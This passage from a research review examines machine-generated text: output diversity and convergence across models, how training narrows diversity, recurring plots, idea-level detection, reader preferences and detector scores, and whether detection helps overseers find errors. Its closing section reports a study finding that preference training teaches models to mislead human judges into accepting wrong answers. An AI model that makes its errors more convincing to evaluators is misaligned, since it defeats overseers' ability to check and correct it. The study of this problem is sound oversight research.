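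HUSE has limits as a measure of quality and diversity. Its quality score measures only whether ratings separate machine text from human text, so machine text that raters preferred would also score badly. Its diversity score covers any difference that shows up in the model's probabilities, including word choices that truncation forbids. Computing HUSE also requires the model's probabilities and 20 ratings per sentence.

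*MAUVE* avoids both requirements by comparing whole sets of texts. A program converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content and style. It then groups similar embeddings into clusters and compares the shares of human and machine texts in each one. The score, between 0 and 1, falls when many machine texts are in clusters with few human texts, and also when machine texts are missing from clusters with many human texts. The one-story model's texts would all be in a single cluster, so it would score very low. But a model with one fixed story for each cluster could score well, because the comparison doesn't measure variety within a cluster.

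### How similar models' answers are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, had models answer 100 open-ended requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time", 50 times each. They compared the answers by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The average similarity among one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair of models. Two Qwen models, from the same developer, gave an identical motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

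These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar good answers to the same request have to be. Answers to unrelated requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues describe that figure as a guide to the scale, not a matched comparison. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) examined answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of all pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. So models do repeat themselves, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same request in the same format.

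Schaeffer and colleagues counted recurring ideas by having a language model record what each metaphor about time compared it to. A river appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers from 15 models, and in 90.2% of 2,150 answers from models in the original study. However, time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tested. People have also compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models could be reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

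Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, compared models' answers with human ones. They took 390 prompts in 13 languages from OpenAssistant, a collection in which volunteers had written about three answers to each prompt. They then had 23 open models answer each prompt 50 times.

| Two answers to the same prompt from | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| The same model | 0.857 |
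| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

Comparing one model with several people is uneven, since one person asked 50 times might also repeat themselves. The comparison is still relevant to what users see, because many people now put their questions to the same model. The gap is about half as large in the fairer comparison between different models and different people. Models were more alike than people in every language but Basque, 12 of the 13, and some of the smaller models wrote incoherent text in Basque.

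Some of the gap may come from a shared chat-model style rather than shared ideas. The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones. Davey and colleagues found nearly the same gap when they cut all answers to 500 characters and compared overlapping letter sequences, but they ran that check only on answers from the same model.

Users can also get somewhat more varied answers by rewording their requests. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. The number of different ideas did not rise significantly, and the study did not test whether the more varied answers were as good.

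### What training does to diversity

Preference training can turn a modest majority preference into near-uniform output. Suppose 60% of raters prefer story A to story B, and the base model writes both equally often. A reward model that learns this split will score A higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. The formula for preference training then gives

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=e^{0.41/\beta}\approx 1.5^{1/\beta}$$

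With β = 1, the trained model writes A 60% of the time, matching the raters. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, the odds become about 58 to 1, so the model writes A 98% of the time, even though 40% of raters preferred B.

Much of the loss of diversity can happen before preference training begins. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tracks two versions of the open model Olmo 3 through post-training, one trained to write out its reasoning before answering and the other to answer directly. It measures how much a model's 16 answers to the same prompt differ in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

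| Training stage | Reasoning version | Direct version |
|---|---|---|
| Example responses | −62 | −38 |
| Preference training | −4 | −23 |
| Rewards for checkable answers | +4 | −5 |
| Diversity left at the end | 38% | 34% |

Both versions went through the same kinds of training but on different data. The example responses for the reasoning version came from only two other models, which may explain its larger initial loss of diversity. Those two models had already been post-trained, so some of the narrowing could have come from them. When Karouzos and colleagues trained the base model only with rewards for checkable answers, it kept 93% of its diversity.

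Other studies differ on which training stage reduces diversity most. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured the branching factor, roughly how many next tokens are plausible at each step of a story. For the OLMo 2 model with 7 billion parameters, training on example responses reduced it by 42% and preference training by 21%. For the 13-billion version, the reductions were 15% from example responses and 26% from preference training. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) took a Llama model trained to summarise Reddit posts and tested it on summarising news. Two common kinds of preference training cut its diversity score from 0.46 to 0.21 and 0.24. But when the example responses included only news summaries, the score was 0.30 before preference training and barely changed after it.

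The tendency to converge may already exist in base models. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, trained a Llama base model on about 1,000 example responses, including 30 metaphors, none of them about the five topics they planned to test. For four of those topics, the trained model used one comparison much more often than any other, and that comparison could not have come from the examples. When they added one metaphor that compared time to a sandwich, the model did not follow this example and compared time to a river in 48% of its answers.

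Training on example responses can give a model new favourites. Fortier and colleagues conclude that it can only reveal and strengthen existing ones, but their model learned the odd comparison once the training data repeated it five to seven times. *The One-Word Census* (2026), which compared short answers from 105 models, also found a new favourite. When researchers asked a 32-billion-parameter OLMo base model to "pick a word", it never answered "serendipity" in 199 answers. After training on example responses, that was its top answer, at 14%, and later training reduced it to 2%.

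Lower diversity can be an improvement. If a maths problem has one right answer, a model that stops making varied mistakes becomes less diverse and more useful. Karouzos and colleagues therefore also measured diversity among correct answers only. On one set of programming tasks, 38% of the drop remained, so most of it came from fewer mistakes. On a test of following detailed instructions, 83% remained.

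In 16 attempts at a story, both versions of Olmo fell from the equivalent of 6.9 distinct stories to 2.6, but GPT-4.1 mini preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. A measure of vocabulary would have missed the loss of diversity, because the reasoning version's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its stories became much more alike in meaning.

### Recurring plots

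Embeddings mix content with style, so they can't show exactly what models repeat. In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) instead examined plots, characters and the handling of time. They had a language model infer a writing prompt from each of 10,272 published short stories by human authors. Five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then wrote stories from those prompts. The resulting dataset contains 61,608 stories, averaging about 4,750 words each.

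To find useful features, the researchers had GPT-5.1 convert a separate set of 600 stories into structured summaries, compare summaries of stories written from the same prompt, and propose multiple-choice questions that might separate the sources. After removing duplicates, they had 304 questions, such as how often a story jumps in time. Gemini 3 Flash answered all of the questions for every story, and the researchers trained a classifier on its answers.

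The classifier reached a macro-F1 of 93.2% using only the 257 features that did not concern style, and 96.0% with the style features added. Macro-F1 gives human and machine stories equal weight, although there were five times as many machine stories, and a classifier that labeled every story as machine-written would score about 45%. Plot features show what the machine stories have in common, but classifiers trained on the raw text were better at detecting them, scoring up to 99.9%.

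| Feature | Human stories | Machine stories |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator explains the theme | 52% | 77% |
| No subplots | 57% | 79% |
| Protagonist's choices resolve the plot | 46% | 69% |
| Ending turns on understanding or acceptance | 27% | 47% |
| Bodily sensations convey emotion | 38% | 81% |
| Morally ambivalent protagonist | 59% | 38% |
| Names specific texts or authors | 47% | 24% |

Human stories also had more flashbacks and gaps in chronology. None of these features is enough on its own to identify a machine story. For example, more than half of human narrators also explain the theme. But a classifier can combine many features.

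Russell and colleagues also measured how much the stories varied within each group, because a model could differ consistently from human writers and still be diverse if it made varied choices that people rarely make. Human stories were about a fifth farther from the human average than each model's stories were from that model's average. The five models were also closer to one another than any of them was to the human authors.

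Another of their measures overstates the difference. A story counts as rarer the farther it is from its 25 nearest neighbours, and 24.7% of human stories were among the rarest tenth, compared with 7.1% of machine stories. But five-sixths of the collection was machine-written, so a machine story had many more potential neighbours of its own kind. A fair comparison would use equal numbers of stories from each source.

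The choice of human stories matters too. Editors had selected them for publication, while each model wrote one story per prompt, with no selection. The human authors also wrote without these prompts, which a model later derived from the finished stories. A short prompt may leave out a story's loose ends and lead a model to write a tidier version. To separate these effects, researchers would need people and models to write from the same prompts.

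### How prompts and measurement affect apparent convergence

Models that follow the same prompt should write somewhat similar stories, simply because they were asked for the same thing. In November 2026, Payam (2026), in *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*, re-examined StoryScope's machine stories to see how much the measured similarity depended on the prompts and the coding. He used 213 of the features to compute a distance between stories, and from this a convergence index:

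$$\text{index}=\frac{D_{\text{similar}}-D_{\text{same}}}{D_{\text{similar}}}$$

$D_{\text{same}}$ is the average distance between two models' stories from the same prompt, and $D_{\text{similar}}$ is the average when their prompts are similar but not identical. If these distances were 0.30 and 0.50, the index would be 0.40, meaning that a shared prompt made the stories 40% closer. Across 51,240 stories, the index was 0.409, and it was 0.406 after Payam excluded the features most closely related to each prompt.

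The choice of comparison prompts mattered much more. The index fell to 0.250 for 690 prompts with a particularly close match, and to 0.174 for the 383 with the closest matches. This suggests part of the original figure came from differences between the compared prompts. The smaller groups may also have differed in other ways, so they don't show what the index would be with perfect matches.

Payam then recoded 14 features for 400 stories, starting from AI-assisted labels and without seeing the prompts, the models' names or StoryScope's answers. For these stories and features, StoryScope's labels gave an index of 0.380 and his gave 0.187. The average distance between stories from the same prompt was 0.138 with StoryScope's labels and 0.320 with his, so the automatic labels made the stories look much more alike than his did.

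The two sets of labels often agreed on simple questions, such as whether a story was in the first or third person (85.5%). They agreed much less on how explicit the causal links were (29%) and how much initiative the protagonist took (28.5%). StoryScope's account of tidy, protagonist-driven plots is based on features close to these two. In StoryScope's own check of 240 answers, people and the model agreed strongly. Payam worked alone, and his labels are not necessarily more accurate, but the disagreement makes the exact percentages for individual features less certain.

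The audit included no human stories, so it doesn't undermine the finding that the features separate human from machine stories, and it can't show whether models converge more than people do. Human writers given the same prompt would probably also produce a positive index.

### Machine ideas in human prose

If models' writing repeats certain ideas, a detector might recognise those ideas even after a person has rewritten them in their own words. This would matter for cases like the *Wall Street Journal* opinion piece that Pangram rated as entirely machine-written in August 2026. The author acknowledged using AI, and the editor defended the piece by saying the argument was the author's own, which a detector of machine prose can't check.

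Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *IDEALENS*, trained a detector, IdeaLens, to predict from a document's outline alone whether Pangram had labelled the document as human or machine-written. They had language models outline a million web documents, giving each passage's role, such as "evaluation", and a short description of its content. They then had the outlines reworded to remove traces of the original phrasing. For comparison, they trained a second detector, ProseLens, on the full text, using the same starting model and labels.

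In one test, models wrote documents from human plans that ranged from a bare topic to a full outline. IdeaLens flagged 94.9% of the documents when the human supplied only the topic and 6.8% when the human supplied a full outline. When a machine wrote the plans, IdeaLens flagged more than 96% of the documents at every level of detail, so detailed instructions alone did not explain the drop.

For the opposite case, they created TwiceTold, a set of 50 stories written by 17 computer science students and academics. The writers worked from outlines of 500-word stories by GPT-5.6 Sol but did not see the stories themselves. The table shows how often each detector flagged four kinds of text.

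| Text | IdeaLens | ProseLens | Pangram 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine prose from full human outlines | 6.8% | 86.5% | 92.4% |
| Human stories from machine outlines (TwiceTold) | 68% | 0% | 8% |
| The original machine stories | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 10,000 web documents from before ChatGPT | 0.01% | 0% | 0% |

The contrast between IdeaLens and ProseLens is good evidence that the outline made the difference, since everything else about their training was the same. The 68% is less certain, because with 50 stories the true rate could be anywhere from 54% to 79%. TwiceTold also has no stories that the same people wrote from their own plans, so it is unclear how many short amateur stories IdeaLens would flag anyway. Rajendhran and colleagues acknowledge that it is weaker on short texts. Most of the stories it missed contained fantasy or speculative elements, and their writers had generally added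 events or details of their own.

IdeaLens relies on the content of outline items and hardly at all on their arrangement. Its AUROC was still 0.993 with the items in random order, but fell to 0.601 with only the role labels. In StoryScope, by contrast, structure and chronology helped to separate the sources, though most of IdeaLens's training documents were not fiction.

Among 90,000 outline items, those that the detector rated as machine-like often contained details that would fit almost any subject. One speaker review mentioned "premium audio fidelity", while a human camera review pointed out that the battery door can't be reached when the camera is on a tripod. Machine-like items also claimed more than their evidence supported and left out costs and drawbacks.

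These patterns describe what IdeaLens responds to. It was trained on Pangram's labels, on the assumption that whoever wrote a document's words also had its ideas. Some of the patterns could still matter to a reader. Unlike overuse of the word "crucial", leaving out a drawback makes a review less useful.

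## Whether detectable text reads worse

Text that a detector easily recognises can read worse or better than human writing, depending on who reads it and what they judge. In one experiment, trained writers disliked machine-written literary prose that a detector almost always flagged, while general readers preferred it to the work of trained writers. Another study found almost no correlation between how machine-like a text was, as measured by software, and how highly people rated it. But some features that distinguish machine prose, such as clichés and dense sentences, may also matter to readers.

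### Imitations of 50 authors

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared human and machine imitations of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. The human imitations were excerpts of up to 450 words by 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing. For each excerpt, the writers received 20 samples of the author's prose, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of a passage from the author's work. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. The researchers paired each of the 150 human excerpts, three per imitated author, with a machine excerpt imitating the same author.

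In a second condition, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o separately for 30 living authors by training it further on each author's complete works, leaving out the passage to be imitated. Each fine-tuned model wrote one excerpt, which the researchers paired with all three human excerpts for that author.

The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared the pairs without knowing who had written what. In one task they chose the better-written excerpt. In the other they also saw the author's original passage and chose the excerpt closer to its voice and style. The writers never judged their own work. Altogether the readers made 10,920 judgments.

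Pangram flagged 97% of the machine excerpts produced by prompting alone and none of the human ones. It flagged only one of the 30 fine-tuned excerpts (3%). The table shows the readers' preferences, where an odds ratio above 1 means they favoured the machine text. The percentages for prompted text are averages over the three models.

| Judgment and readers | Prompted, odds ratio | Prompted, machine text chosen | Fine-tuned, odds ratio | Fine-tuned, machine text chosen |
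|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, trained | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| Quality, general | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |
| Style, trained | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Style, general | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |

The odds ratios make the preferences look stronger than they were. Each one divides the odds that readers chose the machine excerpt by the odds that they chose the human one. Choosing one excerpt always means rejecting the other, so if readers choose the machine excerpt with probability $p$, the ratio is the ordinary odds squared:

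$$\text{odds ratio}=\frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

When trained readers judged quality, they chose the fine-tuned machine text over the human text with probability $p = 0.578$. That is odds of 1.37 to 1, so they chose the machine text about 1.4 times as often as the human text. The square of those odds is about 1.87, but this does not mean they chose it nearly twice as often. The 95% interval for their preference runs from 52% to 64% and is based on only 30 machine excerpts.

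Trained readers' preferences also varied between models that Pangram flagged about equally often. When judging quality, they chose Claude's prompted excerpts 43% of the time, which is not clearly different from an even split, but chose GPT-4o's and Gemini's only 19% of the time. Pangram missed about five of the 150 prompted excerpts, so it must have flagged at least 45 of Claude's 50. No one could have predicted from a high detector score alone how much trained readers would dislike a text.

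General readers agreed about quality only slightly more than chance for the prompted pairs. They scored 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, while trained readers scored 0.41. General readers may have more varied tastes, or some may have chosen carelessly, although the researchers excluded people who rushed or gave irrelevant reasons. Careless choices would pull the average towards 50%, so they can't explain a preference for machine text. Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a *New York Times* quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred machine-written passages.

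### Detector scores and reader preference

Chakrabarty and colleagues also tested whether readers were less likely to choose an excerpt the higher Pangram scored it. For trained readers and prompted text, their logistic regression reduces to

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=\alpha+\beta s$$

Here $P$ is the probability that a reader chooses the excerpt, $s$ is Pangram's score from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ sets the odds for a score of 0. The slope $\beta$ was −2.01 for quality and −1.85 for style. For quality, the odds of being chosen were about a seventh as high for an excerpt scoring 1 as for one scoring 0. Both slopes suggest that readers were much less likely to choose detectable text.

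However, the study's supplement indicates that the regression also included human excerpts, since each judgment contributes two rows, one for each excerpt in the pair. Pangram scored nearly all the human excerpts close to 0 and nearly all the prompted machine excerpts close to 1. A line fitted to two such clusters mostly measures the difference between them, so its slope should roughly equal the simple difference in log-odds between machine and human text. The published numbers match almost exactly. For general readers, the slopes below combine the trained readers' slope with the reported adjustment.

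| Judgment and readers | Machine text minus human text | Slope on Pangram's score |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, trained | −2.02 | −2.01 |
| Quality, general | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Style, trained | −1.85 | −1.85 |
| Style, general | 0.06 | 0.03 |

Labeling each excerpt "human" or "machine" would have given nearly the same slopes as using Pangram's score. The regression therefore mostly repeats the finding that trained readers preferred human writing to prompted machine writing. It provides little evidence on whether the more detectable machine excerpts were worse than the less detectable ones, because Pangram gave almost all the machine excerpts the same score.

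After fine-tuning, the trained readers' slope for quality rose to 0.89, and Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning removed the penalty for detectability. But Pangram flagged only one fine-tuned excerpt, so this slope depends on very few texts with high Pangram scores. Even if readers disliked detectable writing as much as before, these data would barely show it.

### How much clichés explain

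Chakrabarty and colleagues used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the connection between detector scores and readers' choices is explained by features of style. They first predicted Pangram's scores from measurements such as cliché density, variation in sentence length and the proportions of different parts of speech. They then added the measurements that helped predict the scores to the regression of preference on detector score. If clichés were one reason high-scoring excerpts lost, cliché density should account for part of the slope.

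Cliché density is the percentage of an excerpt's words that belong to clichés. Claude Opus 4.1 listed possible clichés, two researchers separately marked the genuine ones, and the team counted only those that both had marked.

For trained readers, cliché density accounted for 16.4% of the detector score's effect on preference before fine-tuning and 1.3% afterwards, which is not significantly different from zero. The effect before fine-tuning mostly reflects a comparison of human with machine writing, so the 16.4% suggests that clichés explain about a sixth of trained readers' preference for human text. Cliché density and two other style features together accounted for 25.4%, so about three-quarters of the preference has some other explanation. The readers' comments suggest possible reasons, such as confused metaphors and endings that explain what has just happened.

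Chakrabarty and colleagues take the drop to 1.3% as a sign that fine-tuning reduces artificial features of style rather than merely hiding them. The excerpts they print support this, but the 1.3% is weak evidence because it is a share of an effect estimated from very few flagged texts. The 16.4% is also not a causal estimate, because nobody varied the clichés while keeping everything else the same. An excerpt with many clichés may have lost because of other faults that tend to occur with them.

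### What fine-tuning shows about cause

Fine-tuning made text harder to detect and more popular, but it also changed much else. The models learned vocabulary, references and narrative voices from at least 0.9 million tokens of each author's work, while the human writers had 20 samples. The training was also very close to the final task, because each example paired a summary of a passage with the passage itself. Researchers regenerated AI excerpts that left out required content and had GPT-4o correct errors and awkward phrasing. The human excerpts kept at least some of their errors, including a misspelling of "fantasizing".

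The experiment therefore shows that these changes together improved readers' opinion of the text, but not that readers liked it more because it was less detectable. More likely, learning one author's prose made the text both better liked and harder to detect, since it replaced the general chat-model style with something closer to admired human writing.

The general readers' choices also count against the idea that readers simply like text less when it is detectable. They preferred the prompted text for quality even though Pangram flagged nearly all of it, so whatever made it detectable did not put them off on balance. But their preference rose from 57% for the prompted text to 70% for the fine-tuned text.

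Quality also varied widely among the fine-tuned excerpts, although Pangram classified almost all of them as human. The two groups of readers combined chose the machine text 49% of the time for both Kazuo Ishiguro and Min Jin Lee, and 93% of the time for the memoirist Cheryl Strayed. The figure for each author comes from 72 judgments of a single machine excerpt. Researchers could isolate the effect of clichés by replacing only the clichés in half of the prompted excerpts and having new readers compare the edited versions with the originals.

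### Quality ratings and detector scores

Garcés Arias and colleagues found only a weak correlation between people's quality ratings of texts and the probability, as estimated by the study's classifiers, that the texts were machine-written. The rank correlation was 0.097 (n = 300), on a scale from −1 (opposite rankings) to 1 (identical rankings). If machine-like text generally read worse, the correlation should be negative.

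With a sample of 300, the true correlation could plausibly be from about −0.02 to 0.21, which rules out a strong connection in either direction for texts like these. Inconsistent ratings can weaken a measured correlation, but they would have to be very inconsistent to make a strong one look this weak. If chance accounted for half the variation in the ratings, removing it would raise the correlation only to about 0.14.

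The result is a little surprising. The classifiers could flag a text for being repetitive or incoherent, and readers presumably dislike both, so there should have been a negative correlation. One possible explanation is that fluent, predictable text also looks machine-written and raters often like it, so the two effects cancel out.

The classifiers used only average log-likelihood and lexical diversity, so the finding may not extend to detectors that learn other features. A detector that responds to clichés or formulaic endings might agree more closely with readers' judgments. Trained readers' preferences in the imitation study suggest this but can't confirm it, for the reasons given above.

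### What readers call slop

"Slop" is a popular word for low-quality text that seems to come from a language model. To find out what people mean by it, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, asked 19 experts in fields such as writing, linguistics and philosophy for definitions. From the answers they developed seven kinds of fault:

- density: many words with little information
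- relevance: material that doesn't serve the topic or request
- factuality: false or misleading claims
- bias: a one-sided or overgeneralised account
- structure: repetition and formulaic patterns
- coherence: poor organisation that is hard to follow
- tone: unnatural, wordy or unsuitable language

Three professional copy-editors then read news articles from Russell and colleagues' study and five models' short answers to search queries. They first decided whether each text was slop overall, then highlighted the faulty passages and labelled the faults.

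Each of the seven faults made a text more likely to be judged slop. Relevance was the strongest predictor across the two collections, followed by density and tone. The best predictors varied with the text's purpose. Factual errors and poor structure were the best predictors for the search answers, while style, relevance and density mattered more for news.

Detectors largely miss several of these faults, including factual errors. A detector given only an answer also can't check whether the answer addresses the question. Repetition and formulaic structure are easier to measure, and they are the faults most likely to both help a detector identify AI text and draw complaints from readers.

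The editors often highlighted the same passages, with an average overlap of 64% to 80% depending on the pair. But they hardly agreed on which texts were slop. Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance, ranged from −0.12 to 0.11. Kappa can be misleadingly low when one verdict is much rarer than the other, and the editors called only about a third of the texts slop. But a measure less sensitive to this problem was still only 0.07 to 0.21, although one pair reached 0.42 on news alone. The editors seem to have agreed more about where the faults were than about how many faults make a text slop.

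Automatic quality scores correlated only weakly with readers' overall verdict on whether a text was slop. Shaib and colleagues tested a reward model that an earlier project had trained to rate writing quality. Its scores had a correlation of 0.25 with the slop label for news and 0.15 for the search answers. For news, they correlated more strongly with the number of highlighted faults, at 0.48. The correlations with the slop label must be weak partly because readers assign it so inconsistently.

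General-purpose models were no better as judges. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini received the same guide as the editors but labeled only 3% to 8% of the texts as slop, and their agreement with the editors was close to zero. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

The editors' guide described slop as low-quality machine-generated text. Editors may therefore have been more likely to call an article slop if they suspected that a model had written it, whatever its quality. The label is a poor test of whether detectable text is worse, because it may partly measure the editors' guesses about authorship.

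### How hard machine prose is to read

Machine prose may also take more effort to read. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, counted constructions that psychologists have linked to slower or harder reading. In September and October 2026 they collected 120 chats, 45 coding sessions and 980 essays from 14 models. They class nine of the models as at or near the leading edge, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The table lists some of the constructions, with examples from the models.

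| Construction | Example | Why it can slow readers down |
|---|---|---|
| Noun used as a verb | "calendar it" | The reader has to reinterpret a familiar word |
| Several nouns in a row | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | The reader has to work out which nouns belong together |
| Lifeless subject with a living creature's verb | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail" | The reader expects a person or animal |
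| Relative clause without "that" | "the job you hate" | Nothing signals that a new clause has begun |

All nine leading models used inanimate subjects with such verbs more often than human writers. In the essays, all nine also used rare word sequences more often. Most put more distance between related words, such as a subject and its verb, and strung more nouns together. In chats, most left out "that" more often.

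The human texts were only a rough match for some of these tasks. Student essays are a reasonable comparison for essays on the same topics, but the chats were compared with film and television subtitles. Someone giving advice about savings accounts will naturally use more strings of nouns than a character in a film.

As a second comparison, Clark and colleagues machine-translated each sentence into Japanese and back into English, which changes the wording but keeps most of the meaning. The difficult constructions generally became less common, especially in chats and coding, so simpler wording was usually available. But machine translation moves any text towards common phrasing, which may explain part of the drop.

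Training that rewards correct answers and discourages length may be the cause. Clark and colleagues tested this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to turn structured data into sentences. When they penalised longer answers, the model increasingly chose the shorter of two grammatical versions, for example by leaving out "that". In the runs without a penalty for moving away from the original model, it chose the shorter version more than 98% of the time. People use both versions, depending on context.

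The habit spread to similar constructions that the model had not practised, but to only one of four unrelated ones. This shows that a length penalty can produce denser prose, but it doesn't show that such a penalty explains the style of commercial models. The style is also not inevitable, since Claude Opus 5.5 used fewer difficult constructions than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons.

These are counts of constructions, and no readers took part. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) comes closer to measuring effort by predicting how long people would take to read each word. It predicted longer times for machine text than for matching human text, although the machine text's words were on average 6.51% less surprising in context.

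Text that is easy for a model to predict can still be slow for a person to read, because a word may be rare in general but predictable in context. After "myocardial", the word "infarction" is almost certain, but many readers will still slow down. A detector that relies on perplexity would count such a word as a sign of machine authorship.

Medical answers show a similar pattern. In *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026), standard readability formulas rated unprompted answers from GPT-5 and Claude as harder than answers by physicians. The models wrote more simply mainly when the researchers gave them specific style instructions or had them rewrite text. The formulas reflect word and sentence length, so they can't show whether patients understood the answers.

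People also write dense prose without language models. In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) analysed 14,262 papers published between 1982 and 2026 at a leading conference on human-computer interaction. The prose grew denser and harder to read, but the change in word choice began before researchers could have used language models. Kosch and colleagues conclude that language models sped up an existing trend.

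Text can also be detectable without these difficult constructions. In the essays Clark and colleagues studied, the smaller Llama models used rare word sequences and inanimate grammatical subjects about as often as students did. Yet in Anand and colleagues' study, Pangram flagged nearly all the text from open chat models.

### Four cases

GPT-4o's prompted imitation of the novelist Tony Tulathimutte is an example of detectable text that readers judged worse. It describes a man who comes out to his family and colleagues by email, and it belongs to a group of excerpts of which Pangram flagged 97%. All three trained readers who compared it with one writer's version preferred the human text. Two objected to a simile that likened the following weeks to an overcooked spaghetti noodle, and two complained that the ending repeated or explained what the reader already knew.

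General readers can prefer text that a detector flags. When judging quality, they chose GPT-4o's 50 prompted excerpts over human ones 62% of the time, although Pangram must have flagged at least 45 of those excerpts. Trained readers chose the same 50 only 19% of the time, so they mostly preferred the human writing.

Text can go unflagged and still be worse in some way. GPTZero flagged none of the 30 fine-tuned excerpts, including the imitation of Tulathimutte, but in 59 of 72 judgments readers found a human excerpt closer to his style. The imitation was worse only as an imitation, since readers chose it for quality in 40 of 72 judgments. A good detector should also leave poor human writing unflagged. For example, Shaib and colleagues print a human-written news article in which their copy-editors highlighted several passages as slop.

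The fine-tuned imitation of Han Kang also passed GPTZero, and readers chose it over human excerpts in 64 of 72 judgments of quality and 69 of 72 of style. In the scene, a mother gives birth alone in her house in winter and loses the baby. Claude's prompted version likens her pain to continents being torn apart, while the fine-tuned version mostly describes what she does, such as boiling water, cutting thread and wrapping the baby in a scrap of white cloth.

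## Whether detection helps an overseer find errors

Suppose a model answers 100 medical questions and gets 20 wrong. A good detector correctly flags all 100 answers as machine-written, but this does not show which 20 are wrong. An overseer, meaning anyone who checks a model's answers to correct, reject or reward them, usually already knows that a model wrote them. To find the errors, the overseer needs a score that differs between right and wrong answers.

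### When origin is evidence of error

Bayes' rule shows how much a flag changes the odds that an answer is wrong:

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{flag})}{P(\text{right}\mid\text{flag})}=\frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})}\times\frac{P(\text{flag}\mid\text{wrong})}{P(\text{flag}\mid\text{right})}$$

In the example, the odds are 20 to 80 before anyone runs the detector. The detector flags every answer, so the last ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. A detector that missed a few answers would be no more useful if it missed right and wrong ones at the same rate.

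Knowing which answers a model wrote can help an overseer find errors when people and models both supply answers. Suppose a website has 100 answers by people, 10 of them wrong, and 100 by a model, 20 of them wrong. A random answer has a 15% chance of being wrong, and one correctly flagged as the model's has a 20% chance. If people had got 30 wrong instead, the unflagged answers would need more checking. The overseer therefore has to know each source's error rate to use the flag, and even then the flag doesn't help to choose among answers from the same source.

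A detector's score may vary among one model's answers, and that variation could be related to errors. This can be tested by computing an AUROC for errors, which is the chance that a random wrong answer scores above a random right one. A detector could have an AUROC of 0.99 for telling AI text from human text and an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance, for errors.

### Judging truth and judging origin

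Readers can often judge whether a text is true without recognising whether a human or a machine wrote it. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Interrupting the Chain*, analysed 2,438 judgments by 504 participants on JudgeGPT, the website they also used to study whether people recognise machine-written news. Participants rated each news fragment's origin and truth on separate scales. Overall, they were correct about origin 58.4% of the time and about truth 68.1% of the time. The table shows the results for machine-written fragments.

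| Machine-written fragments | Truth judged correctly | Origin judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| True | 65.8% | 44.6% |
| Fake | 75.1% | 58.6% |

Participants suspected a machine more often when the fragment was fake. If half of these fragments were fake, a verdict of "machine" would raise the chance that a fragment was fake from 50% to 57%, and a verdict of "fake" would raise it to 69%. Suspecting a machine was therefore weak evidence that a fragment was fake, and asking participants directly about truth worked better.

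People's advantage in judging truth over origin may shrink during a long session. Participants' accuracy at judging whether a text was true fell from 71.2% in their first ten judgments to 60.9% in judgments 21 to 30, while their accuracy at judging whether a human or an AI wrote it stayed at about 56%. The comparison did not adjust for differences between the people who stopped early and those who continued, so tiredness is only one possible explanation.

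Accuracy on origin was 47.8% for the faster half of the judgments and 56.4% for the slower half. The overall figure of 58.4% is higher than both, so it must cover a different set of judgments. All the models date from 2024 or earlier. Fake news is probably easier to spot than an ordinary mistake in an otherwise careful answer.

### Preference training and convincing errors

Preference training can make mistakes harder for people to find. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, showed this with two small, now obsolete models. One answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The judges earned more for correct verdicts.

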